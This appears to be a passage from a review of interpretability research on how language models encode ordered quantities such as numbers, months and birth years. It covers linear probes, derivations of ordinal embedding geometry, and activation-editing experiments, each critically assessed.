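In Mistral, the scale looks logarithmic along the first component and roughly even along the fitted direction, although both rank the numbers well. (The two directions come from different layers, and the figure of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28.) AlQuabeh and colleagues say the spacing differs because fitting stretches the scale towards the target values. The spacing along a supervised probe is therefore poor evidence of the spacing in the model. In Pythia and Mistral, the letters also lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did by size, so part of the number line in those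 two models may reflect only how many tokens a number takes up.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between whole hidden states instead of choosing a direction. He tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. In the later half of the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, differences in logarithms always predicted the distances better than plain differences did. For numbers in Llama, at the layers where the pattern was strongest, differences in logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%.

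A linear scale was easy to outperform on durations and lengths. Measured in years, a second, a minute and an hour are all practically zero, so on a linear scale they would sit at almost the same point. The result for numbers up to 1,000 is more informative.

Some earlier studies concluded from successful linear probes that models encode numbers linearly. Cacioli points out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can fit it too. Cacioli's own probes couldn't settle the question, because with only 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions they gave an R² of 1.0 at every layer.

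Cacioli points to how often numbers occur as a possible cause. Among six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^(−0.77). According to theories of perception, a system with limited capacity will devote most of its precision to common values, which for a distribution like this produces something close to a logarithmic scale. The match is suggestive, but nobody has trained models on text with a different distribution of numbers to see whether the scale changes.

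### Learning an order from neighbours

Frequency may explain the spacing of a scale, but not why there is an order at all. Psychologists have long studied a similar question in people and animals, under the name *transitive inference*. Someone who learns only that A comes before B, B before C, and C before D can usually work out that A comes before D.

One way to infer the order of two items from known pairs is to give every item a position on a mental line and compare positions. The other is to walk along the chain of known pairs. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) shows that, with some noise, comparing positions is more accurate for items that are far apart, while walking the chain is more accurate for items that are close. People and animals usually do better on distant pairs, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*.

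Nishit Singh's *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* tested small transformers in the same way, each with one layer and about 50,000 parameters. Singh trained them on the 28 comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order of 15 items, counting both directions, and tested them on the other 182. The networks learned the training pairs almost at once and the distant pairs only later, as the items' embeddings moved onto a line. Positions along the first principal component reached a correlation of 0.96 with the true ranks. The networks were also more confident about distant pairs.

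After the peak, accuracy on distant pairs fell and the line became less straight. Singh reports all results from the point in training where the networks did best on distant pairs, so they show how such networks perform at their best rather than at the end of training. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found a similar result with seven items. Its transformer, also trained only on neighbours, beat chance at every distance and was more accurate on distant pairs and on pairs that included the first or last item.

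### Why a line costs least

Singh explains the line by *weight decay*, the penalty on large weights mentioned earlier. Suppose the network compares items by their scores sᵢ = **w** · **x**ᵢ along a fixed direction **w** of length 1, and training requires neighbours to differ by at least some margin γ:

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ.

Weight decay favours the embeddings with the smallest total squared length, Σ‖**x**ᵢ‖². By Pythagoras, each ‖**x**ᵢ‖² is sᵢ² plus the squared length of the part at right angles to **w**. That part doesn't affect any comparison, so it is zero in the solution with the smallest total, and every item lies on the line through the origin along **w**.

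It remains to find the scores that minimise Σsᵢ². Singh shifts blocks of items to show that no gap can be wider than γ, but there is a shorter way. For N items with mean score s̄,

Σ sᵢ² = N s̄² + (1/N) Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ)²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. Each difference sⱼ − sᵢ is made up of j − i neighbouring gaps, so it is at least (j − i)γ. The total is smallest when every gap is exactly γ and the mean is zero. Five items with γ = 1 would have the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

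The argument assumes that the network compares items by one linear score. It then explains why nothing else should remain in such a network's embeddings.

### Why the ends stretch

In the trained networks, the middle items bunched together and the two end items lay further out. Singh attributes this to the number of comparisons, since an end item has one neighbour and a middle item has two, which supposedly lets the ends drift outward with little penalty. But the problem we just solved already includes that asymmetry, and its solution is evenly spaced. Moving an end item outward always adds to the total length, and no constraint requires it.

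The stretching does follow if we use the loss that the networks were actually trained on. This loss has no fixed margin and keeps rewarding wider gaps, though less and less. Write gₖ = sₖ₊₁ − sₖ for the gap between items k and k + 1. The scores then minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + (λ/2) Σ sₖ²,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Let pₖ = 1/(1 + e^(gₖ)), the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer for that pair. A wider gap means a smaller pₖ. Setting the derivative with respect to sₖ to zero gives

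pₖ₋₁ − pₖ = λsₖ,

with p₀ = p_N = 0 because the end items have only one neighbour. Adding up these equations shows that the scores again average zero. Above the middle of the order, sₖ is positive, so pₖ is smaller than pₖ₋₁ and each gap is wider than the one below it. Below the middle, sₖ is negative and the gaps widen in the other direction. The gaps therefore grow towards both ends.

We can see why by adding the equations from item k + 1 to the top, which gives

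pₖ = λ(sₖ₊₁ + … + s_N).

At each gap, the loss must offset the total pull of weight decay on all the items above it. This total is largest for the middle gaps, so pₖ must be largest there and those gaps must be the narrowest.

For five items and λ = 0.01, the gaps are 2.87, 2.47, 2.47 and 2.87. With weaker weight decay, all the gaps widen, but the difference between the outer and inner gaps approaches a constant (about 0.41 for five items and 1.39 for fifteen). The relative spacing therefore becomes more even and approaches that of the fixed-margin solution. Singh's point about single neighbours does matter, but only when the loss is of this kind and weight decay isn't negligible.

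### Digits, months and sizes in a pretrained model

Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and adjectives of size from "tiny" to "gigantic". Because the order might not lie along the first principal component, Singh used whichever of the first three correlated best with rank. The correlation was 0.81 for digits (on the second component), 0.41 for months, and between the two for sizes. The first component for digits mostly separated 0 from the rest.

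With so few items, the best of three components can correlate well with rank by chance. If all three were unrelated to rank, the best would reach 0.81 on ten digits only about 1% of the time, but it would reach 0.41 on twelve months nearly half the time. The 0.41 is therefore poor evidence that the months lie on a line. It is also poor evidence for Singh's interpretation, that the calendar is a circle, because if a clean circle filled the first two components, at least one of them would correlate with rank at 0.56 or more.

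The fitted directions for the three sets were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer, and Singh concludes that each kind of order has its own axis. Singh may be right. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* likewise treats ranks as specific to one ordering in a trained network that compares items by position. But directions fitted to about ten items in a space of 1,536 dimensions are mostly noise, so even two estimates of the same direction could be nearly at right angles, as in the noise model described earlier. A better test would be to rank the size adjectives with the digit axis.

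### Shapes predicted from word co-occurrence

Nobody trained Qwen on comparisons between months, so its geometry needs another explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur together. They start from the association between two words i and j,

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. Word-vector models learn the main patterns (the top eigenvectors) of this table of associations.

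For months, the association depends mostly on how many months apart the two are, so January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December. The patterns of any such table are waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month m the coordinates

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which is a circle. Faster waves add ripples to it.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve. Its first component is a sine wave centred on the middle of the timeline, and it turns back shortly before each end. If the association between two years falls by a factor of e over half the timeline, the wave turns back about 11% of the way in from each end, so the first component alone would put the years near each end in the wrong order. A linear probe can correct this by adding faster waves. For evenly spaced points, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks roughly in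 proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. On this account, the probe assembles the rank axis for years from several waves, and the model needn't have a direction devoted to the year.

The theory also explains why such shapes are hard to destroy. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. A handful of other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

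This makes Barenholtz's explanation more exact by predicting the shape of an ordering as well as its existence. The proofs cover only word-vector models, though the predicted curves also match hidden states in large language models. Unlike fixed vectors, those models can use context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is the month and not the verb, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

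*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. Its test case came from *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), which asked seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters what lies near various objects in the night sky, without mentioning coordinates. In all but one model, a linear probe could place held-out objects on the celestial sphere, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

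If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts a rippled sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of the months' circle. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in five of the seven models. They also built word vectors from four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens. The objects' positions in these vectors matched their true places in the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, about as close as the theory predicts for so little text.

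## Whether models use the direction

To learn whether a model uses an attribute that a probe can decode, researchers have to change the model's representation of that attribute and see whether the output changes.

A probe can succeed on vectors the model doesn't use and do poorly on vectors it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image encoder to count between 1 and 10 black shapes. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total from the vector of a single shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in a vector from a picture with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying one shape's vector from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The network takes its answer from a separate summary vector, and Huang and Chang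 suggest that the patches no longer affect that vector by the last layers.

### Patching along an axis

In its usual form, *activation patching* means running a model on two inputs and copying a hidden state from one run into the other. Heinzerling and Inui instead edit the state along a single direction:

**x**′ = **x** + α**u**,

where **x** is the hidden state, **u** is one of the partial least squares components fitted to the property, and α is the strength of the edit. Their test has six steps:

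1. Fit the components to 1,000 entities and set aside 100 others.
2. Ask the model about one of the 100, for example "In what year was Karl Popper born?", with an instruction to answer in one word.
3. While the model processes the question, add α**u** to its hidden states around the end of the name.
4. Record the number in the answer.
5. Repeat this for 80 values of α, which span the range of the training entities on that component.
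6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between α and the stated number, then average over the 100 entities.

The edit covers five layers, centred 30% of the way through the network, and up to four tokens: the last token of the name, the two before it and the one after. Editing this widely is meant to counteract *self-repair*, in which later layers partly undo a change made at a single point.

### Karl Popper's year of birth

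Without edits, Llama 2 13B correctly dates the philosopher Karl Popper's birth to 1902. The table shows its answers after edits along three of the components, with strengths scaled so that −1 and 1 are the ends of the range.

| Edit strength | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
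| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Component 1 is most strongly linked to the model's answers across people, but editing along component 5 changes the model's answer for Popper's birth year in a more orderly way. So the direction that best predicts an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. But this comparison covers only one person, and component 1 loses most of its points because the answer strays to 1619. The best predictor is also a weighted combination of all the components, while the table shows edits along one component at a time. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that edits along a single component are probably too simple.

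The correlation can be high even when the values are implausible or the edits change the answer in only one direction. Edits along component 2 never make Popper any older in the model's answers, yet the correlation is 0.87. The model's unedited answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, is 40,000. Edits along the first population component move that answer from 12,000 at one end, through 1.3 billion, to 7.5 billion at the other, with a correlation of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui think the model may jump to the two larger numbers because they were once the populations of China and the world, and so appear often in text.

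### Effects and side effects

Over the 100 held-out entities, the average correlation is 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was by far the hardest of the six properties to decode, but it responds to edits more regularly than birth year.

Heinzerling and Inui then added three more properties, for a total of nine, and checked whether edits meant for one property also changed the answers about others.

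| Model | Effect on the intended property | Effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |

In the 7B model, a "birth year" direction is therefore almost as much a direction for everything else. (The 0.85 is hard to square with the individual results. The paper gives it a spread of 0.07, but if two of the nine values were 0.55 and 0.65, their standard deviation would be at least 0.13. The two sets of figures may come from different calculations.)

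One explanation is that the properties share a direction running from small numbers to large ones, which the model turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The other is that the properties are correlated in reality. People born later die later, so editing someone's birth year should arguably change their year of death too. In the 13B model it does, with a correlation of 0.68.

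Real correlations can't explain most of the side effects. A town has no year of birth, so birth years and town populations have no real correlation. Some real correlations are negative. Higher places tend to have fewer inhabitants, for example, so raising a town's elevation should lower its stated population. But the side effects are nearly all positive, if the reported correlations keep their signs. In the 7B model, the correlations average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so at most 2 of the 72 pairs of properties could be at zero or below.

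A shared direction would also explain why longitude responds worst. In the western hemisphere, degrees of longitude decrease as you move east, so a direction that only makes numbers bigger would push places there west instead of east. Population is harder to explain, because a bigger number always means a bigger town, yet population still reaches only 0.65.

Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the 13B model has both a shared direction and more specific ones. To check, we could average the directions for all nine properties, remove that average from each, and repeat the edits. If the birth-year direction still changed birth years but not populations, the model would have a direction specific to birth years.

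### A direction that predicts but does nothing

Whether editing along a direction has any effect can depend on how researchers fitted it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three directions for birth year in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted one by ordinary least squares, one by ridge regression, and one by *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction to change the model's answers as intended, regardless of how well it decodes birth year.

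Instead of adding a chosen amount, they swapped values between people. They took the hidden state of one person (the base) and gave it another person's (the source's) position along the direction **v**:

**x**′ = **x**_base + (**v** · **x**_source − **v** · **x**_base) **v**.

The model then completed "[name] was born in 19". With no edit, the mean squared error between its predicted decade and the source's decade was 13.7. Swaps along the least-squares direction had no effect, leaving the error at 13.7. Swaps along the ridge direction lowered it to 7.1, and swaps along the trained direction lowered it to 6.4.

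On the fifth of the people held out of the fitting, the least-squares probe still explained about 62% of the variance in birth years, compared with 72% for ridge. An axis can therefore rank new people fairly well without affecting the model's output about them.

Emneby and colleagues trace this to the weight each method gives to a principal component of the hidden states,

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with birth year, s² its variance, n the number of people and λ the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies gets a huge weight if it has even a slight accidental covariance with birth year. The least-squares direction consists largely of such components. People differ so little along it that a swap typically moves the hidden state about 13 times less than a swap along the ridge direction. That alone could make the swaps ineffective, but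 a search among the 100 components with the largest weights found no combination that changed the answers either.

Even the better directions give only partial control. If each swap moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way from the base's to the source's, an error of 7.1 would mean it moved 28% of the way, and an error of 6.4 would mean 32%. Always answering with the average decade would give an error of about 6.9, assuming the model's unedited answers are accurate and the people are paired at random. The swaps are evidence that birth year has some influence through these directions, but most of its influence must take other routes or depend on other layers and tokens.

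### Release dates: one neuron and a curve

A *neuron* is a unit in a layer that computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, computes a number that has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although nobody trained it to track dates.

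They gave the model prompts about a song, a film and a book, each ending "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a fixed value on every token. Changing that value was enough to change the decade the model predicted for all three works. For comparison, they varied nine other neurons in the layer in the same way.

They also set the neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where its next-token predictions worsened most. In only two of the ten was the next token part of a year. Most of the others were titles or names, typically of albums and singles. The neuron may therefore track something like recent pop culture, of which dates are one part. A neuron they identified as tracking location gave a similar result. In seven of its ten worst cases, the next token was a code for a tropical climate. Predicting climate from location is the kind of further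 inference that Marcus demanded of a world model, but a neuron that only detected tropical places would produce the same result. The lists cover only the worst cases, so they don't show how much the model relies on these neurons overall.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats release date as a curve through three dimensions instead of a line. For every year from 1950 to 2020, Modell added the vector for that year's point on the curve to the hidden state at the last token of a title, separately at each of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers. He used 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. The edits raised this probability, with the largest increase at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. They rarely stopped the model from giving a valid year, except when the target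 was in the 1950s. Landing within two years of a target is a much stricter test than showing a rising trend. However, Modell doesn't compare the curve with a straight line, so it is unknown how much following the curve helps.

### Comparing two people

If a model orders people by birth year along a direction, it could use their positions to decide who is older. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They started with 5,000 Wikidata entities, removed those whose birth year, death year or latitude the model got wrong, and paired the rest into 5,000 yes-or-no questions.

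With the best of ten prompt wordings, Llama3-8B got 75.6% of comparisons right for birth years, 74.8% for death years and 56.0% for latitudes. Guessing would get 50% right in each case. Having learned two values is evidently not enough for the model to compare them reliably.

They then fitted partial least squares with five components to the hidden states at the last token of each name in the comparison question. R² was above 0.8 for all three attributes. They also added a multiple of the first component to the second name's hidden state and counted how often the answer changed. For birth and death years, this changed clearly more answers than adding a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small, as we might expect if the model is mostly guessing. Birth-year comparisons in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave results similar to Llama's.

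El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves both values from a linear subspace and then compares them. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it counts any changed answer as a success. In the question about Messi, moving the second person's birth later should only change "no" to "yes". Since they kept only comparisons that the model had answered correctly, an edit that just disrupted the model's processing could also change the answer and count as a success. Comparing the results with edits along a random direction only partly rules this out. Hidden states vary little along most random directions and a lot along the first component, so a push along that component might do more damage regardless of what it encodes.

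Two further tests would be more convincing. If the model compares positions along the direction, a small edit should reverse the order of two people born a year apart, while a pair born a century apart should need a large one. For the second test, Heinzerling and Inui ask whether the model gets a comparison wrong when the two entities are in the wrong order along the direction. That test needs the model's wrong answers, which El-Shangiti and colleagues filtered out.

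### Edits stop working halfway through

In these studies, an edit at the name works better in earlier layers than in later ones. Heinzerling and Inui got the best results between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, and Emneby and colleagues at layer 8 of 32. El-Shangiti and colleagues found no effect after about the halfway point in any of their three models. In Modell's experiment, the effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20.

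Probe scores, by contrast, stay high after the halfway point, so a name's hidden state still contains the attribute in the later layers, but editing it there has no effect. The model has probably already copied the relevant information from the name to later tokens, much as in the image encoder that counts shapes. The time neuron in layer 19 is consistent with this, because Gurnee and Tegmark held its activation fixed on every token, including the last one before the answer. But their tabulated probe scores come from 60% of the way through the model, which is about layer 19 in the 7B model. To claim that a model uses an axis, a researcher should test the axis at the layer and token where the probe was fitted.

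### What would count against use

An edit can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model's answer is x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 3), where x₂ rises with birth year but never exceeds 2 in ordinary text. On ordinary text, x₂ therefore has no effect on the answer. Yet setting x₂ to 5 adds 20 years to the answer, and increasing it from 3 upwards raises the answer steadily. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper on detecting such cases, reports that researchers disagree about how common they are in practice.

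Editing a hidden state often pushes it outside its normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this for three common methods, and even swapping in values from other natural states doesn't prevent it. For example, if a group of hidden states fills a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Leaving the normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

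Heinzerling and Inui limit each edit to the range of the training entities, but an edit can still push an entity near the top of that range above it, and edits in five successive layers may add up. Modell multiplies the vectors for each year by 100. By the paper's definitions, the unscaled vectors estimate how far a state normally shifts with the release date, so edits of that size would be far outside the normal range. The model still outputs valid years after the edit, but it may not be producing them in its usual way.

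An effect is also weak evidence that a model uses a direction if random directions produce a similar effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales each random vector to the same length as the real edit, so that only the direction differs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests a direction for whether a model's answers are correct, and found that random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Heinzerling and Inui report no such comparison for their edits, but random edits are unlikely to produce the mostly positive side effects they found, because random edits should lower numbers as often as they raise them.

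The opposite test is to remove the attribute. Projecting out a direction **d** replaces **x** with

**x** − ((**x** − **μ**) · **d**) **d**,

where **μ** is the average hidden state, so every entity gets the same position along **d**. If the model needs the direction, its answers should get worse. A drop in a probe's accuracy is not a substitute. Bassi and Tomar replaced three directions of the hidden states with those of a token that had a different value. For Python indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while three random directions made no difference. But they had chosen the directions because the average states for different values differ most along them, so the probe was bound to suffer. They say themselves that they didn't test whether the model's output changes.

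The most demanding test so far of an ordered attribute concerns grammar. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they are biased towards one form. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, extracted vectors from Llama models as they processed sentences with 22 such verbs. Adding these vectors while a model processed a new sentence shifted its preference between the two forms by an amount that depended on the verb's bias. They then edited the bias, b, within the vectors. Replacing b with 1 − b reversed the relation between bias and preference, and giving every verb the same extreme value flattened it. Random damage to the vectors could also flatten the relation but would be unlikely to reverse it.

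The same vectors also contained a measure of how surprising each verb's form had been. Editing this measure changed the models' preferences. But the models respond more strongly to surprising sentences when they process them directly, and adding the unedited vectors didn't reproduce this effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain this information but that the models don't use it when the vectors are added in this way.
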